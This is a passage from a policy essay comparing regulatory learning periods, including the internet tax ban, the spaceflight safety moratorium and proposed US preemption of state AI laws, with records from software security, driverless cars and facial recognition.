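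Online shopping also flourished without the law that the FTC had proposed. In 2000 the commissioners cited a forecast that privacy fears, if not addressed, could cost online retailers up to $18 billion in sales by 2002, and argued that electronic commerce would not reach its full potential without legislation. People told pollsters that they distrusted websites but kept buying from them. Supporters of regulation had also made a prediction, and the growth of online shopping gave it little support.

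It is harder to show that restraint caused the growth. The United States already had most of the world's internet users and nearly all the significant internet companies in 1997, and Alibaba and Tencent later became giants in China under a very different government. American policy was also less hands-off than its reputation suggests. Werbach's 1997 paper notes that the FCC exempted internet providers from certain charges for using the telephone network, and that state regulators widely required flat monthly rates for local calls. Both decisions limited what telephone companies could charge, for the benefit of internet users.

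The lack of a privacy law may not have been essential, even if Section 230 and the FCC's policy were. Congress could have protected websites from liability for their users' posts and still required them to explain what they did with personal data. Studies have found that Europe's data protection law imposed costs on smaller companies, but that law is much stricter than what the FTC proposed in 2000.

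Downes (2014) made a broader case for restraint, recommending "digital Darwinism", which means letting the market correct its own failures until a narrow intervention can clearly do better. This allows regulation in principle, but applying it requires an agreed way to tell when intervention would clearly do better. The FTC commissioners of 2000 and 2001 could not agree even with survey results in front of them.

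Other participants think that the government waited too long. Gigi Sohn, a former FCC official, told the same conference that policymakers had wrongly taken competition for granted. The number of internet service providers had fallen from about 7,000 to a handful, and a few technology companies had become so powerful that reversing the change would be very difficult. Werbach agreed that he and his colleagues had been "too naïve" about how powerful new companies would become. In *The Regulated End of Internet Law*, Marsden (2020) offered a "requiem" for the argument that governments should not regulate the internet.

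The state laws show that legislatures could still write privacy rules, and companies could still follow them, decades after the FTC's first survey. But a federal law has become harder to pass, partly because it now has to either override the state laws or build on them. Privacy would have been easiest to protect in 1997, when browser makers could have protected users by default before an industry depended on tracking them.

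## Laws that suspend regulation for a learning period

Congress never said how long it would wait for evidence about online privacy, but for two other subjects it set a waiting period by law. Such a law creates a learning period, a fixed time during which regulators may not issue certain rules, so that experience can build up first. The law has to state who may not act and until when. It can, but need not, require a report on what people have learned.

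One of the two laws covers internet taxes and the other the safety of people aboard private spacecraft. Spaceflight is outside computing, but advocates of a moratorium on AI rules cite both laws as precedents.

### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred state and local governments from taxing internet access for three years. It also barred multiple taxes on electronic commerce, as when two states tax the same sale and neither gives credit for tax paid to the other, and discriminatory taxes, as when a book is taxed more on a shop's website than at its counter. States that already taxed internet access could continue. There were 13 of them at the start, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*.

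The act assigned the research to a 19-member Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce. The statute, reproduced in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act*, drew three members from the federal government, eight from state and local governments, and eight from business and consumer groups. The commission had 18 months to study how governments taxed internet sales, and the statute suggested topics such as the effect of untaxed sales on shops and state budgets. The report was due well over a year before the ban ended, which left Congress time to use it.

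The commission needed the votes of two-thirds of its members, or 13 votes, to make a finding or recommendation. Neither the state and local group nor the business and consumer group could reach 13 without votes from the other, even with all three federal members on its side. In 2000 the business members, led by the chairman of AT&T, proposed to extend the ban for five years, abolish existing taxes on internet access and exempt digital goods such as downloaded music, along with their physical equivalents. Their plan got only 11 votes, but according to InternetNews' *Taxing Commission Approves Report to Congress*, the commission then voted 10 to 8 to send its report to Congress without a formal recommendation. The chairman, Governor Jim Gilmore of Virginia, called it "hugely successful in elevating the visibility" of the issue, although Congress had asked for a study and the issue was already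 well known.

Congress extended the ban eight times, once for 11 days, and made it permanent in February 2016. The ban once formally lapsed for 13 months between extensions. Some learning took place, but Congress never named a result that would lead it to let the ban end. In the 2004 extension, Congress told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the ban's effects on state revenue and broadband adoption. The office published two reports in 2006, and in 2007 Congress extended the ban for another seven years. Congress also adjusted the definition of internet access as technology changed, adding broadband over telephone lines and excluding internet phone calls.

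The cost to states is uncertain. By one estimate, states and localities could have raised up to $6.5 billion a year if all of them had applied their sales taxes to internet access. The Congressional Research Service thought it unlikely that all would have done so, since several of the 13 states that had taxed access dropped their taxes voluntarily and California passed its own ban. The seven states still taxing access in 2016 collected a combined $563 million or so a year, and Congress ordered them to stop by mid-2020.

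The benefit is uncertain too. Cheaper access probably brought some people online, but by 2013 only about 6 percent of Americans who did not use the internet gave the cost of access as the reason. Many of those who saved money would have paid for a connection anyway. The case for the subsidy was therefore weaker when Congress made it permanent than in 1998.

This ban was separate from a larger dispute, though people often confuse the two, over whether a state could make an online shop in another state collect its sales tax. Under *Quill*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision, a state could require this only of sellers with a physical presence there. Buyers were supposed to pay an equivalent tax themselves, but few did. The commission's study could have helped Congress settle the matter, but Congress never passed a law on it. The Supreme Court dropped the physical-presence requirement in June 2018,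 in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, and nearly every state with a sales tax has since made large out-of-state sellers collect it. Two decades of delay had not prevented action, but in the meantime local shops had to compete with sellers that did not collect the tax.

### Passenger safety in commercial spaceflight

In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft during launch and re-entry. The FAA could still regulate to protect the public on the ground. In place of safety rules, companies had to tell passengers in writing about the vehicle's safety record and warn them that the government had not certified the vehicle.

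The law also allowed, but did not require, the FAA to write a rule about a design feature or operating practice that killed or seriously injured someone on board, or created a high risk of doing so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), only the 2014 crash of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, which killed a crew member on a test flight, has met this condition. The accident investigators did not recommend new regulations, and the FAA issued none.

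The ban originally ran until October 2012. Congress extended it to 2015, then to 2023, and then by a few months at a time. In May 2024, Congress extended it to January 2025 (SpaceNews, 2024), and in December 2024 to 1 January 2028. If the ban ends then, it will have lasted about 23 years instead of the original eight.

The early extensions had a reasonable basis, because Congress had set the learning period in years but companies could learn only by flying. The FAA licensed or permitted only 15 commercial flights with people aboard from 2004 through 2020. Flights then became more frequent, with 27 between January 2021 and June 2024.

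### Measuring readiness for spaceflight rules

In 2015 Congress asked for measures that would show when the spaceflight industry and the government were ready for safety rules. It also required regular progress reports and an independent review. These provisions went further than the internet tax law, which called for a study but included no measure of when the ban had achieved its purpose.

The FAA proposed its indicators in 2017. Some concerned the industry's size and safety, such as how many companies offered flights and how willing insurers were to cover them. Others concerned shared knowledge, such as whether companies reported safety problems to one another and had agreed on voluntary standards. A third group concerned the government's own readiness. The FAA set no target values for the indicators and described them as a flexible guide for Congress rather than a pass-or-fail test.

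The appendix to the FAA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities* lists the status of the learning period as one of the indicators of the government's readiness, under the heading of legal authority to move to a new safety system. The learning period's ban on regulation therefore counted as a reason the government was not ready for it to end.

In 2019 the FAA told Congress that neither it nor the industry was ready for regulation. In 2023 it decided that both were, mainly because the industry had grown. Most of the knowledge Congress had hoped for was still missing. Companies had not set up a voluntary system for reporting safety problems, and their standards were less advanced than expected. According to the FAA, companies feared that reporting a problem would put off investors or reveal an expensive lesson to a competitor, and the law did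 not protect their safety data as it did for airlines. The FAA also said that the absence of regulation had left the people writing voluntary standards without boundaries or direction. If that is right, the ban on regulation was delaying some of the learning it was meant to allow.

RAND conducted the independent review under a contract with the FAA. In *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) found that significant work on voluntary standards remained. They could not assess individual companies' safety practices because the companies treated them as proprietary. Many of the FAA's indicators were too vague to measure, and interviewees struggled to name any result that would show it was time to end the ban. The researchers advised Congress to let the ban expire and give the FAA more resources, but did not recommend particular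 rules or say when the FAA should issue them.

The FAA paid for this review and stood to gain authority and money from its advice, but the companies also had a stake. All the American companies flying people into space sat on a committee that advised the FAA, and they unanimously supported the learning period. The committee replied that flights were still infrequent and operators few, and it thought the industry would be ready only when flights were "routine and the flight rates substantial, which could take decades". A SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could freeze designs early and delay safer ones. In April 2025 a second industry group, convened by the FAA to advise on future rules, concluded that existing arrangements were appropriate for an industry in "an early development phase", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*.

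The industry was right that there had been too few flights for reliable statistics. By May 2025 there had been 51 missions and one fatal accident. But waiting for statistics could take far longer than any learning period. NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to keep the estimated risk of losing a crew below 1 in 270. A vehicle would need about 800 flights without a loss to show, from flight records alone and with 95 percent confidence, that it met this standard. At the whole industry's 2021 to 2024 flight rate, that would take about a century. NASA faced the same shortage of flights and based its requirement on engineering analysis of each design.

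According to the Congressional Research Service, the latest extension did not require new reports or updates to the old ones. A separate bill in the U.S. Congress would have prohibited new passenger-safety rules until the government met a list of conditions. The first was that it had decided licence applications on time over a two-year period. Anyone could check that condition, but it measures how fast officials process applications rather than how much is known about safety.

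### Thierer's proposal and the 2025 moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, argued in 2024 that Congress should create a learning period for AI, and made the case to a House subcommittee in May 2025. He feared that hundreds of state AI bills would subject companies, especially small ones, to conflicting rules. He proposed that Congress block most new AI-specific regulation for several years, while existing laws, such as those on fraud, discrimination and defective products, continued to apply. He cited the internet tax ban and the spaceflight law as precedents.

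The precedents show that Congress can suspend regulation without an obvious disaster. The internet kept growing, and no paying passenger had died on an American commercial spaceflight by May 2025. But both laws limited who could be hurt. The tax ban cost states revenue, but they could have resumed collecting the tax once it ended. The spaceflight moratorium left risks with passengers who had signed a consent form, and the FAA could still protect everyone else. AI can harm people who never agreed to its use, and some of that harm may be irreversible. Thierer's proposal relied on existing laws to deal with it.

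In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the ban mostly as a way to keep state legislators from blocking a federal AI law, rather than as time to learn about AI. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports him saying that state legislators "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and that their resistance had prevented a federal privacy law the year before.

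State privacy laws have made a federal one harder to pass, but Congress had not acted before that obstacle existed either. When California passed its general privacy law in 2018, Congress had done nothing for 18 years about the FTC's request for a privacy law.

The Senate changed the ban into a "temporary pause" and made states' access to a federal infrastructure fund depend on compliance, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. A late version cut the term to five years. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the provision would have blocked, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving vehicles, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

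The House version's ban was as long as a learning period, but it did not create a commission, require a study of AI's effects or name a finding that would end the ban early. Bullock, a legal researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the House version would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

### Federal preemption since the Senate vote

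Supporters of the moratorium then looked for other ways to make federal law override state law, which is called federal preemption. In December 2025 they failed to get it into the annual defence bill. According to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025), that proposal would also have overridden most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules.

President Trump turned to an executive order instead. StateScoop quoted him as writing that AI would be "DESTROYED IN ITS INFANCY" if companies needed approval from 50 states. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* described a draft order that called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to suggest which laws to challenge. Trump signed an order along these lines on 11 December. It assigned research and set a deadline, but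 it directed officials to study the state laws rather than the technology.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability and not to create a new rule-making agency. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that a lack of consensus could cause the effort to fail.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered the most detailed proposal in June. Their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but let states regulate how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the affected laws would include the frontier AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

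Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included several evidence-seeking rules. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the main ones:

- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish their procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents to a federal AI centre within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
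- Independent organisations licensed by the centre would audit large developers and judge whether their precautions were adequate.

Bullock considers this draft the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, because a federal agency could set minimum standards for disclosures and audits that state governments lack the capacity to design. But he thinks it would do more harm than good as written, since courts might read the preemption clause to cover much more than the three frontier laws. He also points out that a developer might not have to act on an auditor's criticism. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum and prevent states from responding to new harms.

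In July, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill based on the draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules by early December 2026.

### What each law asked people to learn

The AI proposals can be set beside the two older laws to see how far each provided for learning.

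| Measure | Who could not act | First term | Who had to report | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | States and localities | 3 years | A commission, within 18 months | The expiry date |
| Spaceflight ban, 2004 | The FAA | 8 years | From 2015, the FAA and an independent reviewer | The expiry date, with an exception for rules after accidents |
| House AI moratorium, 2025 | States and localities | 10 years | Nobody | The expiry date |
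| Obernolte and Trahan draft, 2026 | States and localities, for laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Developers, auditors and federal agencies | The expiry date |

The 2026 draft was the only AI proposal with much of a plan for learning, and the plan was most detailed on jobs. The Labor Department would choose at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, forecast employment in them two, four and eight years ahead, and regularly check the forecasts' accuracy. Such forecasts can be publicly shown to be wrong. The plan was less detailed on rules for AI models. The Government Accountability Office would identify federal laws that burden AI innovation, but the draft's section-by-section summary lists no matching study of what states would lose by giving up their own laws, and it does not tie the end of preemption to any audit result, incident or forecast.

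A short term is therefore the main protection against a mistake, but the history of the older laws gives little reason to rely on it. Congress extended both laws every time they came up for renewal, often in large bills on other subjects, such as government spending and defence, which members had strong reasons to pass whatever they thought of the learning period. The companies that benefited wanted each extension, and Congress never had to report why the previous term had been too short. Three years of preemption could become permanent in the same way, unless Congress wrote into the law what evidence would justify renewing it.

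## Records of systems in use: software security, driverless cars and facial recognition

In 2016 two groups of American experts advised governments not to regulate AI as a whole. Their advice had no end date, unlike the learning periods that Congress wrote into law. They expected much of the missing knowledge to come from use, as companies put AI into cars, clinics and offices and governments watched the results. The records of software security, driverless cars and facial recognition show how much people learned this way, and why they learned far more about cars than about the other two.

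### Expert advice in 2016

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) convenes a panel of experts every few years. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016. In it, Stone, Brooks and colleagues wrote that policy should encourage helpful innovation and spread expertise, and should not aim simply for "more" or "stricter" regulation. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* in Issues in Science and Technology, they thought attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided" because AI had no clear definition and its risks varied too much between uses.

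The AI100 panel supported some regulation. Its *Guidelines for the Future* compared privacy regulation in several countries. The panel thought detailed rules in Spain and France had taught companies to avoid fines, while broad goals, tough transparency requirements and real enforcement had worked better in Germany and the United States. It wanted governments to keep re-evaluating AI policy in light of "evidence from fielded systems".

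AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)* gives the panel's three recommendations to governments, which are to hire people who understand AI, fund studies of its social effects, and remove obstacles to research on the fairness and safety of AI systems. One obstacle was that a researcher who tested a company's system without permission might break federal laws on computer fraud or copyright. The panel did not say who should collect the evidence from systems in use, or which findings should lead to a rule.

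The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* the following month. Most people who answered its request for comments thought broad regulation of AI "inadvisable at this time" and wanted agencies to adapt existing rules, such as those for cars and aircraft. The White House had more specific plans for learning than the Stanford panel did. The Department of Transportation would work with companies to share more safety data, and a government subcommittee would watch for milestones in AI and report them to senior officials.

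One suggested milestone was a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks. Language models were doing this by 2023, but the White House had not said what should happen once a system reached the milestone. Officials had also agreed with the experts who thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and concluded that concern about it should have little impact on current policy.

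The White House noticed a serious gap in the evidence. Airlines shared incident reports with one another, but the car industry had no comparable system. Only fatal crashes were reported nationally, while states and cities recorded the rest in different ways or not at all. Without consistent reports of minor crashes and near misses, a driverless car would have to cover many more miles before anyone could tell whether it was safe.

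### Warnings about software security, 1991 and 2002

Software had the same gap, and experts had been pointing it out for 25 years. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) warned that accidents and attacks would become more disruptive unless people designed and used computers more responsibly. It recommended a set of generally accepted security principles and a central collection of incident data, both managed by a new private foundation, ideally chartered by Congress.

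The committee had very little data of its own. In the chapter *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, it reported that most knowledge of security breaches was anecdotal and that estimates of total losses ranged from millions to billions of dollars. Some victims chose to forgo an insurance payment rather than admit a breach. The committee suggested learning from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and publishes the causes.

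It did not treat the lack of data as a reason to leave software companies alone. Buyers could not judge how secure a product was, so they would not pay for security. A company that added security before its rivals could charge extra for only a year or two. Customers also had little legal recourse, because by opening the package they accepted a licence that disclaimed most responsibility.

The committee rejected strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, because even exceptional care cannot remove every error from complex software. But tools for finding errors existed, and many companies did not use them. The committee therefore thought the industry "sufficiently mature" to bear some of the cost of failures, and asked Congress to consider how much. It acknowledged that heavy liability could deter investors and delay useful products.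 Agreed security principles would reduce this danger, because companies would know in advance what a court would expect of them.

The National Research Council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002) reviewed a decade of the council's reports on cybersecurity and concluded that "not much has changed with respect to security as it is practiced." The country's ability and willingness to deal with attacks had become worse relative to the threat. Organisations still hid attacks to avoid embarrassment, and nobody had set up effective reporting.

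The federal government had tried to create a market for secure products by publishing security criteria known as the Orange Book. Companies built systems that met the criteria, but agencies refused to buy them because the systems were slower and did less than ordinary products. The council now suggested that legislators consider making vendors liable and requiring reports of breaches that threatened critical services.

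States adopted part of the idea. California passed a law in 2002 requiring organisations to tell people when their personal data was stolen, and every state had such a law by 2018. These laws made many breaches public for the first time, but the resulting record covered victims rather than dangerous products, because the laws did not require anyone to identify the faulty software responsible.

### Waiting for an engineering standard

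Apart from the need to protect innovation, opponents of liability could argue that software had no agreed standard for judging negligence. A court can call a builder negligent because engineers broadly agree on how to build a house. Wolfgang Kandek of the security company Qualys told the Financial Times, in a remark quoted by Durusau, that software had no such principles accepted across the industry. In response to the 2002 report, eWeek's *Security* similarly noted that liability depends on shared assumptions about what counts as adequate security. According to the National Research Council's *Critical Information Infrastructure Protection and the Law* (2003), participants at a symposium also disagreed about whether to pursue attackers or the companies whose products let them in.

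In 2023, the Biden administration proposed legislation to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* found the plan troubling. Just Security's *Bugs in the Software Liability Debate* supported some liability but warned that researchers still had little evidence about which security practices reduce harm. Few people had run studies of software security comparable to medicine's randomised trials, and some licences forbid customers to publish tests of a product's performance. Without independent evidence, companies could hire experts to persuade a court that whatever they had done was reasonable.

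The difficulty was real, but waiting did little to remove it. Companies held much of the evidence and had no duty to release it. Congress never chartered the foundation that was supposed to collect incident data and write the principles. A legislature that waited for a standard therefore depended on agreement among the companies that would have to meet it.

A law might also need less agreement than opponents assumed. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Jim Dempsey argued that experts had already identified enough specific defects to form a minimum legal standard. He accepted that existing guidelines were not definitive enough to support liability, because they describe how developers should work rather than what a safe product looks like. He proposed instead that companies could use good development practice as a defence if they met a higher standard. With a minimum standard based on defects,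 a court could penalise an obvious mistake, such as giving every device the same password, without first deciding what perfect practice was.

### European laws and the American position

The European Union stopped waiting in 2024 and adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in Europe. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, they will also have to ship products with secure settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, check the components they take from others, and fix flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years.

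A second law, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. If defective software injures someone, damages a consumer's property or destroys personal data, the manufacturer can owe compensation even if it was not negligent, and it cannot use its licence to exclude that liability. Member states must apply the directive to products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive goes further than the American committee of 1991 wanted, although it covers only certain kinds of harm and the victim must generally prove a defect.

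Europe acted before researchers had measured which practices work. The ban on known vulnerabilities resembles a standard that Just Security had criticised in 2023. Popular components tend to have more known flaws because more people examine them, so a developer could comply by choosing obscure components that nobody has checked. The act's requirement to test products regularly should limit this problem, but it is too early to know how well. The new reports of exploited flaws will help to show whether the rules work, and no earlier period of waiting had produced such evidence.

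The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In 2022 the White House told agencies to get a statement from each software supplier that it followed certain secure practices. Officials approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*. On 23 January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the government-wide requirement, calling it "unproven and burdensome", as Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports. Calling it unproven was fair, because agencies had used the form for less than two years. The evidence that it was burdensome was weaker. Steve Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his group had not found it especially burdensome and had mainly objected that it left out some recommended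 practices.

The federal approach now relies more on cooperation. On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts had more doubts about whether it could get flaws fixed than about whether it could find them. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

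An earlier federal programme persuaded hundreds of companies to pledge to build safer products. Its former leaders, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, have started their own organisation to continue the work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). Congress has not passed the liability law proposed in 2023. The Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) traces the same design questions through decades of discussion.

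### Driverless cars from guidance to compulsory reports

Federal policy on driverless cars also began with voluntary measures. In September 2016 the Department of Transportation asked manufacturers to assess their cars on 15 safety points and promised to update its guidance as data came in. In 2017 the department reduced the list to 12 points and stressed that nobody had to submit anything. The House passed a bill on driverless cars that year, but the Senate did not.

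States had more control. California has required a permit to test driverless technology on public roads since 2014, and test companies must report every collision within ten days. Arizona attracted companies by requiring much less. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The governor suspended Uber's tests within days. The National Transportation Safety Board later urged the federal government to require safety assessments, because few developers had published one.

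Instead, in June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless systems or advanced driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot. It did not need a new law, because it already had the power to demand information about possible defects. This evidence-seeking rule partly filled the gap that the White House had described five years earlier.

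NHTSA published the first results of its crash-reporting order in June 2022. Over about ten months, companies had reported 130 crashes of vehicles with driverless systems and 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of which involved Teslas. NHTSA warned against using these totals to rank companies. The order did not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles had driven. Tesla's cars also sent crash data back automatically, so Tesla probably learned of crashes that other manufacturers missed. In 2025 NHTSA kept the order but narrowed it and gave companies more time to report.

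Compulsory reporting also gave regulators a way to punish dishonesty. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the company had misrepresented its technology's safety. Cruise had left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

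### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has the longest record of driving without anyone at the wheel. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's calculation that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026.

Waymo's researchers explained their method in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention, where they applied it to an earlier part of the record. They counted the crashes that Waymo had reported to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and divided them by the miles driven. For human drivers, they used police records and traffic estimates from the same areas, and gave more weight to the streets where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human crash rate, because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the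 police.

Removing that last adjustment would still leave an advantage of about 74 percent, down from 82 percent, if the 2026 comparison assumes, as the earlier work did, that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also found 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers would have generated.

The comparison has other limits:

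- Waymo's employees carried it out. Outsiders can check the crash reports but depend partly on Waymo for the mileage.
- The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.
- Waymo keeps changing its software, so the average describes many versions, including some it no longer uses.
- The result applies only to Waymo. A rival with different sensors or less testing could do much worse.

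As in spaceflight, deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. At the national rate the White House gave in 2016, about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.7 deaths in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars caused no deaths over that distance, the evidence that they cause fewer than human drivers would fall just short of 95 percent confidence.

Crash statistics can also miss dangerous behaviour. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car crashed, so these events would not have affected its injury rate. Most of Waymo's driving record also came from city streets, because it had opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. The company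 paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating in cities, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

### Why people learned more about cars

Car crashes are easy to count because they happen at a particular time and place, often leave damage, and usually involve somebody with a reason to report them. Governments also had decades of crash counts for human drivers to compare with those for driverless cars, whereas the makers of ordinary software had no such baseline.

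Permits let regulators act on what they learned without needing legislators to pass a new law. California could stop Cruise entirely, for example, while restricting Waymo only on freeways. A company that wanted to keep its permit had a strong reason to collect good evidence and publish it. Waymo's openness was therefore partly a result of regulation, though publishing its good record was also good advertising.

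Companies had to file reports, so they could not publish only their successes. Others also kept track of problems that caused no crash. San Francisco's fire department logged dozens of times in 2023 when driverless cars got in its way. In 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses about 20 times, and Waymo recalled its software.

Driverless cars are therefore a good example of learning by use, which the economic models treat as a reason to let adoption proceed. But the risk also fell on people other than the passengers, such as Herzberg, who had not agreed to take part in a test. Arizona could have required more of Uber before her death without stopping companies from learning on the road.

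### Facial recognition talks and tests

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of measurements and compares them with those of other faces. It can check that a person matches a passport photo, or search a database to identify an unknown face. In February 2014 the Commerce Department invited companies and privacy groups to agree on voluntary rules for commercial use. Nine privacy and consumer groups walked out in June 2015, saying companies would not accept even a rule requiring consent before using the technology to identify a stranger on the street by name. The remaining participants published recommendations in 2016 that did not require consent.

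The groups had walked out over a disagreement about rights, and more evidence would not have resolved it. Evidence about accuracy was already available before the talks began. In a 2012 study that few people outside the field noticed, researchers including an FBI scientist tested commercial systems on police photographs and found them less accurate on women, Black people and young adults.

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research used 1,270 photographs of African and European members of parliament to test three commercial systems that guess a person's gender. The worst system misclassified 35 percent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from identifying someone, so the result did not show how often the police would arrest the wrong person. But it led the companies to improve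 their products, and later tests found much smaller gaps.

In December 2019 NIST published a much larger test of identification itself. It had run 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs of about 8.5 million people. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In database searches, some of the most accurate algorithms showed little or no measurable difference between groups. The results supported testing each product before use, because the problem was widespread but not inevitable.

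Developers submitted their algorithms to NIST voluntarily, and Amazon, which was selling its system to police, did not submit one. NIST also tested the algorithms in a laboratory rather than as police used them. A police force might search with a blurred image or trust a weak match, and no federal rule required it to count the resulting errors. In 2016, researchers at Georgetown University needed more than 100 public records requests to find out that police face databases included about half of American adults.

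### Local bans and limits

San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, before NIST's report, and Boston followed in 2020. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Several companies stopped selling the technology to police in 2020, and IBM left the general facial recognition business. Bills in Congress to halt federal use failed.

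The tests clearly affected some of these decisions. Virginia largely banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021, but in 2022 it allowed them to use systems that were at least 98 percent accurate in a NIST test and whose accuracy varied little between demographic groups. This is one of the few cases in computing where a legislature made a specific test result a legal requirement.

People also objected to facial recognition because it threatened their privacy. A system that identifies everyone correctly makes it easier to follow people from place to place, so better performance can increase that threat. Improvements should therefore have made people who were worried about errors more favourable, but they gave those who feared surveillance more reason to object. Waiting for better tests could help only the first group decide.

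### The Illinois law of 2008

Illinois regulated biometric data before most of these uses existed. A company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint had gone bankrupt in 2007, and customers did not know what would happen to their data. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 required private companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face. The legislature cited its uncertainty as a reason to act, writing that "the full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known."

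The law still applied when the technology changed. Facebook later began using facial recognition to suggest names for people in photographs, and paid $650 million to settle a claim that it had done so without permission, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview AI under the same law, because the company had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a search service for police. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

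The law lasted because it regulated the collection of biometric data rather than a particular product. It worked in practice because individuals could sue. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it, and no attorney general brought a case until 2022.

Private lawsuits also produced the law's main cost. Illinois courts decided that people could sue without proving further harm and that each scan could count as a separate violation. White Castle, a restaurant chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints to see their pay records, estimated that it might owe $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited damages for repeated scans to one payment per person. Lawmakers needed 16 years of experience to correct the penalty, but they did not have to rebuild the law. The act also exempted government agencies, so it gave people no direct protection from police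 use.

### Who held the records and who had to publish them

The three technologies differed less in how much evidence existed than in who controlled it.

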